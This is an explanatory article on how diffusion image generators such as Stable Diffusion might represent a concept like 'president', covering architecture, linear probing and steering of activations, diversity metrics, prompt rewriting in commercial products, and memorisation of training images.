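# How text-to-image models represent a concept such as "president" internally

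## How a prompt becomes an image

A text-to-image model is a set of neural networks that turns a short written description (the prompt) into a picture. Diffusion models do this by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until an image remains. A diffusion model given the prompt "a photo of a president" twice, with different starting noise each time, produces two different pictures that have much in common. This similarity suggests that something inside the model represents "president", and researchers have tried to find this representation, take it apart and change it. Their success has depended a good deal on which of the model's internal numbers they examined, so it helps to know what those numbers are and the order in which the model computes them.

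Stable Diffusion is a convenient example because anyone can download its weights. It is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). It has three trained parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), a denoiser uses those vectors to guide how it removes noise, and an autoencoder converts between pixels and the smaller grid of numbers the denoiser works on.

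### From words to vectors

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A common word such as "president" takes one token, and a rare word takes several. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000 entries. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* that this vocabulary includes famous people, emojis and a single token for the video game Fortnite. Each entry has its own row in a large table, and that row is the token's word embedding. The embedding of "president" is the same whatever words surround it.

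The text encoder then computes a new vector for each embedding in the sequence. It is a transformer, a network in which each position can use information from other positions, but in this encoder a token can use only itself and the tokens before it. The vector at "president" therefore depends partly on "a photo of a", and the vector at the end-of-text marker can depend on the whole prompt. "The vector for president" could mean either the fixed vector from the table or the context-dependent one from the encoder.

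Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and texts in one shared vector space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the $N$ true pairings and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Their batch size was 32,768, so each batch had about a billion pairings. CLIP represents a text as one vector, computed from the text encoder's output at the end marker, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the whole sequence of output vectors, one for each token.

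Rombach and colleagues originally trained the text encoder together with the denoiser, but Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's encoder with its weights frozen. After training, either encoder produces the same text vectors for "a photo of a president" on every run.

### Adding noise, and learning to predict it

Most of the information in a digital photograph describes detail that nobody notices, and a denoiser that works on raw pixels uses a lot of computation to process it. Rombach and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder first. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder reduces a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, arranged in a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position.

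The denoiser learns from latents that the training procedure has deliberately spoiled. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, give the recipe, written here for latents:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean latent and $\epsilon$ is a grid of the same size filled with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The index $t$ is the step, from 1 to $T$, and $z_t$ is the noisy latent at that step. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the proportions of the mixture, which ranges from almost pure noise when $\bar\alpha_t$ is near 0 to an almost clean latent when it is near 1. (Some papers write $\bar\alpha_t$ as $\alpha_t$, without the bar.) Ho and colleagues use $T = 1000$ and a schedule in which $\bar\alpha_t$ falls steadily. Their schedule gives a multiplier on the clean image of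 about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, where practically nothing of the image survives.

The training loss is the squared error between the noise that went in and the noise that the denoiser predicts:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

The caption is $y$, and $\tau(y)$ is the set of vectors that the text encoder makes from it. The denoiser, $\epsilon_\theta$, has weights $\theta$ and uses the noisy latent, the step number and the text vectors to estimate the noise $\epsilon$. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences over the whole grid, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over captioned images, draws of noise and steps. In each round of training, the program compresses a captioned photograph, picks a step at random, draws noise, mixes it with the compressed photograph,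 runs the denoiser, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

Predicting the noise is ordinary regression (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), with a target that is known because the training procedure added the noise. The guess that minimises the squared error is the average of all the noises that could have produced the given $z_t$. When the latent is very noisy, many clean images are compatible with it, so the best guess corresponds to a blend of them.

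### Running the process backwards

To make a new image, the program fills a grid with random numbers, calls it $z_T$, and applies the denoiser again and again. No clean image lies underneath this time. The denoiser still predicts "the noise" as if there were one, and by rearranging the noising formula one can read off which clean latent that prediction implies:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y))}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

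This is the predicted final image at step $t$, after the decoder has turned it into pixels. It is available at every step, so researchers can see where the process is heading without running the remaining steps.

Suppose one number in the grid has a clean value of 1.0 and a noise value of 0.5. At step 500 the two multipliers are about 0.28 and 0.96, so the noisy value is 0.28 × 1.0 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.76. If the denoiser predicts the noise exactly, the formula recovers the clean value: (0.76 − 0.48) / 0.28 = 1.0. If the denoiser predicts 0.6, the formula gives (0.76 − 0.576) / 0.28, or about 0.66, which is 0.34 too low. At around step 207, where the multipliers are 0.8 and 0.6, the same mistake of 0.1 would shift the result by only 0.075. An error in the predicted noise therefore distorts the predicted final image much more early in generation, when the noise is heavy, than late.

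For this reason the sampler does not jump straight to $\hat z_0$. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, describe a widely used update, known as DDIM, which takes the predicted clean latent and mixes the predicted noise back in at a slightly lower level:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y))$$

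The denoiser then makes a new prediction from the new latent. The sampler can skip steps. In the example, moving directly from step 500 to step 207 with the mistaken prediction of 0.6 would give 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.89, and the sampler would continue from there. By skipping steps, Song and colleagues made generation 10 to 50 times faster without new training, and samplers with 20 steps are common. When Ho and colleagues displayed the predicted final image throughout generation, large-scale features appeared first and details last.

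The prompt enters at each of these steps through cross-attention, the layers in which positions in the image draw on the text vectors. Rombach and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right) V$$

Each position in the denoiser's working grid supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each token supplies a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The layer computes queries from the image vectors, and keys and values from the text vectors, by multiplying them by matrices of learned weights. Each query has length $d$. The layer compares a query with every key by a dot product, and the softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the weighted sum of the values. If a position has a weight of 0.6 on "president", that token's value vector makes up 60 per cent of the mixture the position receives.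 Other positions can have quite different weights. The queries change from step to step as the latent changes, but the keys and values in a given layer stay the same because the text vectors do.

### Why the same prompt gives different images

Two runs of the same prompt differ only in their noise, since the text is processed the same way each time. The seed determines this noise because a random-number generator started from the same seed always produces the same sequence. Under DDIM, only the starting grid is random, so the prompt, seed and settings fully determine the picture. The older sampler of Ho and colleagues also adds a little fresh noise after each step. The seed determines that noise too if it comes from the same generator.

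The starting noise helps determine an image's high-level features as well as its fine texture. Song and colleagues found that DDIM runs from the same starting noise produced images with similar high-level features, even when the runs used different numbers of steps. In a related experiment with a model of celebrity faces, Ho and colleagues saved a half-finished image at some step and completed it several times with new noise. The completed images differed only in fine detail when the saved image came from a late step, but shared only large-scale features when it came from an early one.

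Most generation also uses classifier-free guidance, a way of strengthening the influence of the prompt. An earlier technique had steered generation with a separate image classifier, which somebody had to train specially on noisy images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dispensed with the classifier. During training they randomly discard the condition in some fraction of cases, so that one network learns to denoise both with it and without it. For a text model, "without" can simply mean an empty caption. At each step of generation the sampler obtains both predictions and combines them:

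$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)) - w\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \varnothing)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ marks the empty condition and $w$ is the strength of guidance. At $w = 0$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values push the result further along the direction from the empty caption's prediction to the prompt's. Many papers and programs instead give the guidance scale $s = 1 + w$, so that $s = 1$ means no extra push. With predictions of 0.3 for the prompt and 0.2 for the empty caption, a scale of 7 gives 7 × 0.3 − 6 × 0.2 = 0.9, well above both predictions. Such a scale is not unusual, and *Diffusion Mental Averages* (Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn, 2026) uses 7.0 in most of its experiments. Guidance improves individual pictures but makes them less varied, so a set of samples reflects this setting as well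 as the trained weights.

### Two kinds of denoiser

In Stable Diffusion, the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ is a U-Net, a mainly convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over the grid). Its first half shrinks the grid in stages while increasing the number of values at each position, and its second half enlarges it again. In one U-Net that works directly on face photographs, an input of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each shrinks to 8 by 8 positions with 512 values each. Researchers call the activations at this narrowest point, the middle layer, h-space. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), which gives those dimensions, treats the middle-layer activations from all the steps together as one point in h-space, while other papers use the term for the layer's output at a single step. For a given model,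 that output depends on the prompt, the step and the seed.

The middle layer is the narrowest part of a U-Net, but skip connections carry activations around it, directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) notes that some of the information therefore never passes through h-space.

The other kind is the diffusion transformer. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) cut the latent into small square patches and turn each patch into a vector, which the network processes much as a text encoder processes a token. A latent of 32 by 32 positions with patches of 2 by 2 yields 256 such image tokens. In their largest model, these pass through 28 blocks, and the number of tokens and the vector length of 1,152 stay the same throughout. The stack has no narrow middle, so it has no obvious counterpart to h-space. Their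 models took class labels as input, and later designs added text. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes two ways of doing this. PixArt-α uses cross-attention, much as Stable Diffusion does, while MMDiT has separate weights for text and image but combines both in one joint attention operation.

Among models with open weights, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL use U-Nets, while PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX Schnell use transformers. Transformers have replaced U-Nets in the more advanced models, but much of the research on internal representations still uses U-Nets. For example, the main experiments in *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) use Realistic Vision v5.1, a variant of Stable Diffusion.

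Some open models are also distilled, meaning they were trained from a slower model to produce images in far fewer steps, often with some loss of variety. The main experiments in *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) use SDXL-DMD, a distilled model that needs four steps.

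## What it means for a model to represent a concept

Someone who says that Stable Diffusion represents "president" may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The outputs are regular. Pictures made from the prompt have things in common, such as a suit or a flag, whatever the seed. A large set of samples can show this without anyone opening the model.
2. The activations carry information about the concept. To show this, researchers fit a simple calculation that predicts something about the picture from the activations, and then check it on pictures that played no part in the fitting.
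3. The model uses that information. This takes an intervention: researchers change the activations and check whether the image changes to match.
4. The information divides into features. The intervention now has to change one thing, say the president's age, and leave sex, dress and setting as they were.

Perfect outputs do not show that a model represents a concept. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions without error by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. It would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game. The paper also explains why a network may not use information that can be read from its activations. The activations could have two parts, one containing the information and another supplying everything the later layers need. Because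 activations are long vectors, a simple calculation will often find something in them that the network ignores.

Li and colleagues add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. An internal model counts as "learned" only if an equally simple calculation could not recover it from the network's input, and as "emergent" only if such a calculation could not recover it from the output. In an image generator, the text vectors for "a president" already contain the word, so a researcher who finds "president" in the denoiser's activations may only have recovered the prompt. Near the end of generation, the latent is almost the finished picture, so finding the president's age there is unsurprising. More telling evidence comes from features that the prompt leaves open and that researchers can read while the picture is still mostly noise.

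### Three imagined generators

Three programs could turn "a president" into a picture in different ways. The first picks a stored photograph at random. The second blends a few known people, giving each a weight. The third has separate settings for age, sex, dress and surroundings, and draws a picture to match. The random seed determines which photograph, weights or settings each program uses.

All three give regular outputs, and all three would pass a careless test of reading and use. The stored-photo program's only internal state is its choice of photograph, which can be written as a list of zeros with a single 1. A linear calculation can recover the president's age from that list perfectly, because it needs only one age per photograph. Moving the 1 also changes the picture. The program fails only when the test includes photographs that were not used to fit the calculation, because the calculation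 has no age for them.

A combination of attributes that occurs in no stored picture is more revealing. Suppose the stored pictures show a man in a suit, a woman in a suit and a man in uniform, but no woman in uniform. Give each picture two coordinates, one for sex (0 for a man, 1 for a woman) and one for dress (0 for a suit, 1 for a uniform). The stored pictures lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the missing one would lie at (1, 1). The stored-photo program can never produce it. The blending program cannot either, provided its weights are never negative and add up to 1:

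$$w_1(0,0) + w_2(1,0) + w_3(0,1) = (w_2,\, w_3), \qquad w_2 + w_3 \le 1$$

The closest it can get is (0.5, 0.5), an androgynous figure in something between a suit and a uniform. The program with separate settings sets both to 1.

However, a blending program that can also subtract could produce a woman in uniform by adding the woman in a suit to the man in uniform and subtracting the man in a suit, which gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1). A new combination therefore rules out storage and ordinary blending, but it does not prove that the program has separate settings. Testing for separate settings requires changing the internal numbers one at a time. In the blending program, raising one number changes the face, age, dress and surroundings together, because each number is the weight of a person, whereas the program with settings has a number that changes only the dress.

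Real models may well blend specific examples. Chefer and colleagues concluded from their decompositions that Stable Diffusion represents "a president" mostly through well-known presidents, and that the faces it generates are interpolations between them.

### What a good decomposition needs

A decomposition describes a concept as a weighted set of simpler elements. Chefer and colleagues, whose method uses words as the elements, require a decomposition to be meaningful, faithful and robust. It is meaningful if a person can understand each element, such as "uniform" rather than "component 1,417". It is faithful if it reproduces the features in each of the model's own pictures of the concept and if the pictures it generates fall within the same distribution. For example, if a tenth of the presidents in the model's pictures wear uniforms, a decomposition into only "suit" and "flag" is unfaithful.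 A decomposition is robust if fitting it with different training pictures or from a different starting point gives the same result.

More than one decomposition can satisfy all three. Suppose the pictures vary in age, $a$, and in formality of dress, $f$. The sum $s = a + f$ and the difference $d = a - f$ describe them equally well, because $a = (s+d)/2$ and $f = (s-d)/2$. A method with a built-in bias towards one of these descriptions will return it every time, so a robust result need not be the only valid one. This is an old problem in research on "disentanglement", which asks when a generative model trained on a dataset recovers the variables that produced the data. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, acknowledge the field's impossibility results, but argue from the success of modern generators that they do separate at least some of the variables.

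The other missing requirement is causal effect. A mixture of "Obama" and "Trump" might reproduce the model's images of presidents even if the model generates them from the word "president" through a different internal process. To show that the model uses these elements, researchers have to change one of them while the model runs on the ordinary prompt and see the expected part of the image change.

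### Reading and moving depth in Stable Diffusion

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) applied both the reading test and the use test to Stable Diffusion 1.4. It studied two aspects of scene geometry, which were how far away each part of the picture appears to be and which pixels belong to the main object. Neither is a concept in the sense that "president" is, but the same method can be used for such concepts too.

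Chen and colleagues read the activations with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector $h$ by a fitted weight and adds up the results, giving the prediction $w \cdot h$. Researchers keep probes this simple because a complicated one could compute the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. Chen and colleagues fitted separate probes for each of the 16 self-attention layers (where positions in the image draw on one another) and for each of the 15 denoising steps. They started with 1,000 generated images and removed any that were corrupted, offensive, without depth or without an identifiable main object. That left 246 images for fitting and 371 for testing. They took the correct answers from two other neural networks, MiDaS for depth and TRACER for the main object.

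The Dice coefficient measures how well the probes located the main object. It is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. At the last step, probes on layers in the upsampling half of the U-Net averaged 0.85, and their root-mean-square error for depth was 0.47. On a copy of the network with random weights, the best results were 0.30 and 0.95. By step 5, the trained network's figures had already reached 0.84 and 0.53, while probes on the autoencoder's own attention layer reached only 0.15 and 0.96. This suggests that the denoiser computed the geometry itself rather than simply receiving it in the latent.

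Chen and colleagues also ran TRACER and MiDaS on images decoded at early steps. TRACER could not find objects that the probe had outlined by step 2, and MiDaS failed until step 11. This comparison somewhat favours the probes, because TRACER and MiDaS worked from the noisy latent rather than the predicted final image, which is much cleaner.

To test whether the model uses the outline that the probe reads from its activations, the researchers shifted the main object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically in an image 512 pixels wide. They then adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe's prediction matched the shifted outline, keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same. If the model uses the outline, the object should move. Over 1,855 such edits, the median Dice coefficient between the shifted outline and the object in the new image was 0.69.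 The unedited images scored 0.46, since a shifted outline still partly covers the object's old position. A similar edit to depth, over the first three steps, reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. In a few images, they also copied an object's depth into an empty part of the scene, and a second object appeared there.

The comparison with unedited images shows that the edits worked, but not that the probe had found the only directions that matter. A random edit of the same size would be a stricter control. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) describes such a control for a vision transformer, which analyses images but does not generate them. The method is to remove the probe's direction from every activation, do the same with ten random directions, and compare the damage.

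### Later tests

Later work supports the finding that properties of a scene can be read from a diffusion model's activations. *StitchEdit* (2026) cites Marigold and its successors, which turn a diffusion model into a strong depth estimator with little further training. This test is more lenient than a linear probe because the training also changes the model. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* reports that a scene's layout can be predicted from activations even before the first denoising step is complete.

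A high probe score can come from cues that are plainly visible in the picture, and harder test images are needed to detect this. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, fitted linear probes for the direction of the camera in eight vision models, four of them image generators. The test scenes contained two spheres whose centres stayed at the same pixels as the camera moved, so their positions in the image revealed nothing about its direction. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probe's average error was 2.1 degrees. A small network that used only measurements of the spheres and their shadows did almost as well, at 2.4 degrees. Their errors differed greatly only at camera positions far from those used for fitting, where the probe's error was 7.7 degrees and the small network's was 63.

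Ding then erased the two directions in PixArt-α's activation space that carried the camera angle. This raised a probe's error at the next layer from 7 to 37 degrees, so the later layers depended on those directions. Yet when Ding set them during generation to turn the view by 90 or 180 degrees, it moved by at most 7 degrees. The spheres' material, their shadows and the texture of the ground changed instead. Saying that a model "uses" information can thus mean that later layers draw on it or that it controls the picture, and PixArt-α uses the camera angle only in the first sense. The test covered only eight reconstructed scenes, and the edits reached only the parts of the network's grid that covered the spheres.

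Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the finished image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At step 6 of 28, it answered more accurately than a vision-language model given the predicted final image, which is a fairer comparison than one given the noisy latents. Its accuracy was low when they withheld the activations or shuffled them between images. It could read layout and lighting early, while clothing, hair and colour became clearer later. But a language model with eight billion parameters can do much of the computation needed to extract an answer, so its success is weaker evidence than a linear probe's of how the denoiser organises the information.

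The work closest to "president" concerns people. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied what Stable Diffusion 1.5 fills in when a prompt such as "a photo of a person" leaves gender, age and race open. (They mention "USA President" as a prompt that consistently produces one person, such as Donald Trump.) A separate classifier labelled the finished images, and linear probes learned to predict the labels from activations during generation. Zaleska and colleagues then used the probe's own weights as a direction for steering:

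$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The distance between the mix of people in the images and a target mix fell from 0.564 to 0.087 for gender, from 0.752 to 0.133 for age, and from 0.558 to 0.266 for race. If the target is an even split, the gender ratio went from about 90:10 to about 56:44. This is good evidence that features the prompt does not mention can be read from the model and that the model uses them. It is weaker evidence for separability, because a change in the proportion of men and women does not show whether age, dress and setting stayed the same in each picture.

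### Features that prompts fail to bring out

Separability is easier to test when researchers control the training data and know which combinations it lacks. Park and colleagues trained small diffusion models on 2,048 images each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. The training data included no small blue circles, just as the stored photographs above included no woman in uniform.

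Early in training, a model asked for a small blue circle produced something close to a familiar combination, such as a large blue circle or a small red one. After about 8,000 training steps, some of the five runs produced small blue circles almost perfectly when asked, while others never did. But two interventions worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. One added or subtracted the component for a property such as "blue" in the model's internal vectors. The other exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Neither worked before then, so they evidently drew out something the model had recently learned rather than supplying it.

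The model still lacked a reliable connection from the prompt to its internal features. Park and colleagues tested this by putting the prompt-processing part of a fully trained model into earlier versions of the same model. With this change, the earlier versions produced small blue circles from about the point in training when the interventions began to work.

A more realistic experiment trained a model on photographs of celebrities, none of which showed a woman in a hat. After two million training steps, prompting the model for a woman in a hat still produced women without hats, but intervening on its internal vectors produced women with hats.

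Incomplete captions make the problem worse. As Park and colleagues masked the word "red" in more of the captions for red triangles, the prompt "blue triangle" produced purple triangles and eventually red ones. With the word masked in half of those captions, the exaggerated prompt reached 100 per cent accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while the plain prompt was still failing in three of five runs after 2,000. Captions for photographs of presidents have a similar gap, since few mention that the president is a man in a suit.

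These are mostly toy models, and in the main experiments the input already gave colour and size as separate numbers, so the separation was not "learned" in the sense of Li and colleagues. A text-to-image model receives "president" as a single token and has to learn any divisions within it from the training images.

The experiments still show that a model can have a representation that ordinary samples do not reveal. If a thousand pictures of "a president" include no woman in uniform, the model may be unable to combine the two features, or it may be able to but never do so for that prompt. More samples from the same prompt may never settle which is true, but an intervention that produces such a picture would show that the model can combine them.

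## The inference from varied samples to an internal representation

Most people who suspect that an image generator represents "president" have never examined its activations. They have run the prompt a few times and seen pictures of different people who all look like presidents. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pictures made from one prompt with different seeds differ from each other.
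2. They differ in recognisable attributes, such as age, sex and dress, while a core stays the same.
3. Stored images or random noise alone would not produce this pattern.
4. Therefore the model has a structured internal representation of the concept.

Varied pictures are evidence that a model represents a concept such as "president" with separable features only if a model without such features would be less likely to produce the same pictures.

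The first premise is easy to check by changing the seed and comparing the pictures, but it is harder to say how much they differ and in what respects.

### Measuring variety

One common measure is the mean pairwise distance. A separate vision network turns each picture into a vector of visual features, and researchers compare every picture with every other. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, define it for $R$ pictures $x_1, \dots, x_R$ of a prompt $c$ as

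$$D(c) = 1 - \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos\big(\phi(x_i), \phi(x_j)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the vision network, and the fraction divides the sum by the number of pairs. Ten pictures make 45 pairs. If the average cosine similarity of those pairs is 0.75, the diversity is 0.25.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, works like a count of the different pictures in a set. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all $n$ pictures, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Dividing the table by $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and the score is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i)$. A hundred identical pictures score 1, and a hundred with nothing in common score 100.

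Neither number tells anyone what differs. A change in the wallpaper and a change in the president's sex can add the same amount. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, therefore count the values of named attributes and calculate their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v), \qquad \hat H = \frac{H}{\log_2 |V|}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the share of pictures with value $v$, and $|V|$ is the number of possible values. The normalised score $\hat H$ is 0 if every picture has the same value and 1 if all possible values are equally common.

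Suppose that a model produces 100 presidents, of whom 95 are men and 5 are women. The entropy is $-0.95 \log_2 0.95 - 0.05 \log_2 0.05$, or about 0.29 bits. An even split gives 1 bit. The other two measures can use the same invented example if two pictures count as identical when they show the same sex and as entirely different otherwise:

| Measure | 95 men, 5 women | 50 men, 50 women |
|---|---|---|
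| Mean pairwise distance | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score | 1.22 | 2.00 |
| Entropy | 0.29 bits | 1.00 bit |

The normalised entropy also depends on the list of possible values. Adding a third answer, "unclear", that never occurs would reduce the score for the even split from 1 to 0.63.

A more serious limitation is that GRADE scores each attribute separately. In a set of 50 pictures of men in suits and 50 of women in uniform, sex and dress each score 1 bit, although they always change together. A set with 25 pictures of each of the four combinations gets the same two scores. Only the entropy of the combinations differs, at 1 bit in the first set and 2 bits in the second. A model that could only switch between two fixed combinations of sex and dress could therefore score the same as one that could change them independently.

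### What varies and what stays the same

In GRADE, a language model writes six prompts for a concept, three set in ordinary situations and three in strange ones, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. None mentions the attributes under study. The image generator makes 100 pictures from each prompt, and GPT-4o answers questions about them, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?" Rassin and colleagues checked these answers on 1,000 images by asking three people about each one. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 90.2 per cent of the time.

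The study tested 12 models on 100 concepts, with 60,000 images from each model. With the six prompts for each concept pooled, average scores ranged from 0.47 for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 to 0.64 for DeepFloyd-M and the early Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 and 1.4. The argument from varied samples keeps the prompt fixed, so the scores for single prompts are closer to that case. These were lower still, from 0.32 for FLUX.1-dev to 0.54 for Stable Diffusion 1.1.

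Rassin and colleagues define a "default behavior" as one value of an attribute appearing at least 80 per cent of the time. This happened in 49 to 70 per cent of single-prompt cases, depending on the model. In one example, 98 per cent of the cookies were round. FLUX.1-dev's pictures of "a princess at a children's party" consistently showed a white princess in a dress and tiara.

These defaults make it harder to identify the unchanging core. Someone looking only at the pictures would include roundness in the core of "cookie", even though it is not part of what the word means. The same may be true of a president's suit.

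Defaults seem to come largely from captions that leave out obvious attributes. Rassin and colleagues took captions that mention a concept but not a given attribute from LAION, the training data of several Stable Diffusion versions, and gave them to the models. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, attribute values had an entropy of 0.62 in the generated images and 0.64 in the real ones, and their frequencies in the two sets correlated at 0.88. The correlation was still 0.72 with GRADE's own prompts, which did not come from the training data.

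This weakens the second premise as evidence of internal structure. Photographs of presidents vary in age, sex and dress because presidents do, so any program that reproduces the photographs will show the same variation. For example, a program that picked stored photographs at random would match the frequencies very well. GRADE also starts with a list of recognisable attributes, so it cannot detect that a model's pictures vary mainly in some other way.

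Asking for an alternative helps show whether a constant feature is a fixed part of the concept or only a default. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) does this systematically by comparing a prompt such as "a table in a living room" with versions that specify an attribute, such as "a glass table in a living room". A visual question-answering model scores how clearly each picture shows each attribute. An attribute's final score is its average score minus the average for the alternatives. If the averages were 0.8 for wood, 0.3 for metal and 0.1 for glass, wood would get 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and glass 0.1 − 0.55 = −0.45.

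Across 30 kinds of everyday object and 494 attributes, the models had strong defaults that prompts could override. Asked for an aeroplane, all four models drew mostly passenger planes and few or no military ones. They also drew wooden tables and perched birds. When prompts named a military plane, a glass table or a flying bird, some of the models, including the large diffusion transformer LDM3.5L, drew them without difficulty, so these attributes were available to those models even though their ordinary samples rarely contained them.

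Teotia and colleagues also found the opposite failure. LDM3.5L drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't specify the wings' position, but had trouble drawing them when it did. Flow-Int, a proprietary model, did the same with full refrigerators. So neither a failed request nor a lack of unprompted examples shows that a model cannot draw something.

For a version of Flow-Int trained on a known set of 12 million images, the default scores in generated images correlated at 0.85 with those in the training images. Flying birds were an exception, fairly common in the training images but rare in the generated ones. DIMCIM excludes people, so none of its results concern presidents directly.

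### Variety from outside the image model

Commercial products can add variety before a prompt reaches the image generator. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique that made DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse when the prompt did not specify race or gender. Some users then asked for a person holding a sign and got signs that read "black" or "female", which suggested that the product was adding these words to their prompts.

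In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it depicted, for example, Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range made no sense. This explanation does not establish how much of the variety came from changed prompts and how much came from the image model's weights.

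Prompt rewriting has since become an openly documented feature. OpenAI's API for DALL·E 3, released in 2023, returned the rewritten prompt along with the image. If a closed product does not return the rewritten prompt, users cannot tell what text the image generator received.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, give a formula that separates the two sources of variety. If a system replaces the prompt $c$ with a randomly chosen rewording $c'$, the entropy of the pictures $X$ is

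$$H(X \mid c) = \sum_{c'} p(c' \mid c)\, H(X \mid c') + I(X; C' \mid c)$$

The sum is the average variety within each rewording. The last term, the mutual information, is the variety that comes from switching between rewordings. Suppose a product replaces "a president" with "a male president" half the time and "a female president" the other half, and the generator always follows the instruction. Within each rewording, the entropy of the president's sex is 0. Switching between them adds 1 bit, so half the pictures show women even if the generator would have drawn only men from the original prompt.

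GRADE's figures suggest how large this effect can be. Across the 12 models, the average score was 0.57 when Rassin and colleagues pooled the prompts for each concept and 0.44 for single prompts. By the formula, differences between prompts account for roughly the 0.13 gap, even though the prompts varied in setting and did not mention the attributes.

In a closed product, samples that seem to come from one prompt may vary because the generator received several different prompts. With open weights, researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the text vectors and changing only the noise.

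### Stored images, patches and new combinations

The third premise rules out storage and noise. Noise alone is not a serious candidate, since it contains no image of a president and a denoiser with random weights would not produce one from it. Storage is a more serious candidate because perfect training would lead to it, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*.

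During training, every noisy latent comes from one of a finite number of training images. The best possible denoiser would compare the latent with all of them. Its predicted final image would be a weighted average of the training images $x_i$:

$$\hat z_0 = \sum_i W_i\,x_i, \qquad W_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

The weights add up to 1, and an image gets more weight the closer its faded version is to the current latent. As generation continues, small differences grow until one image has almost all the weight.

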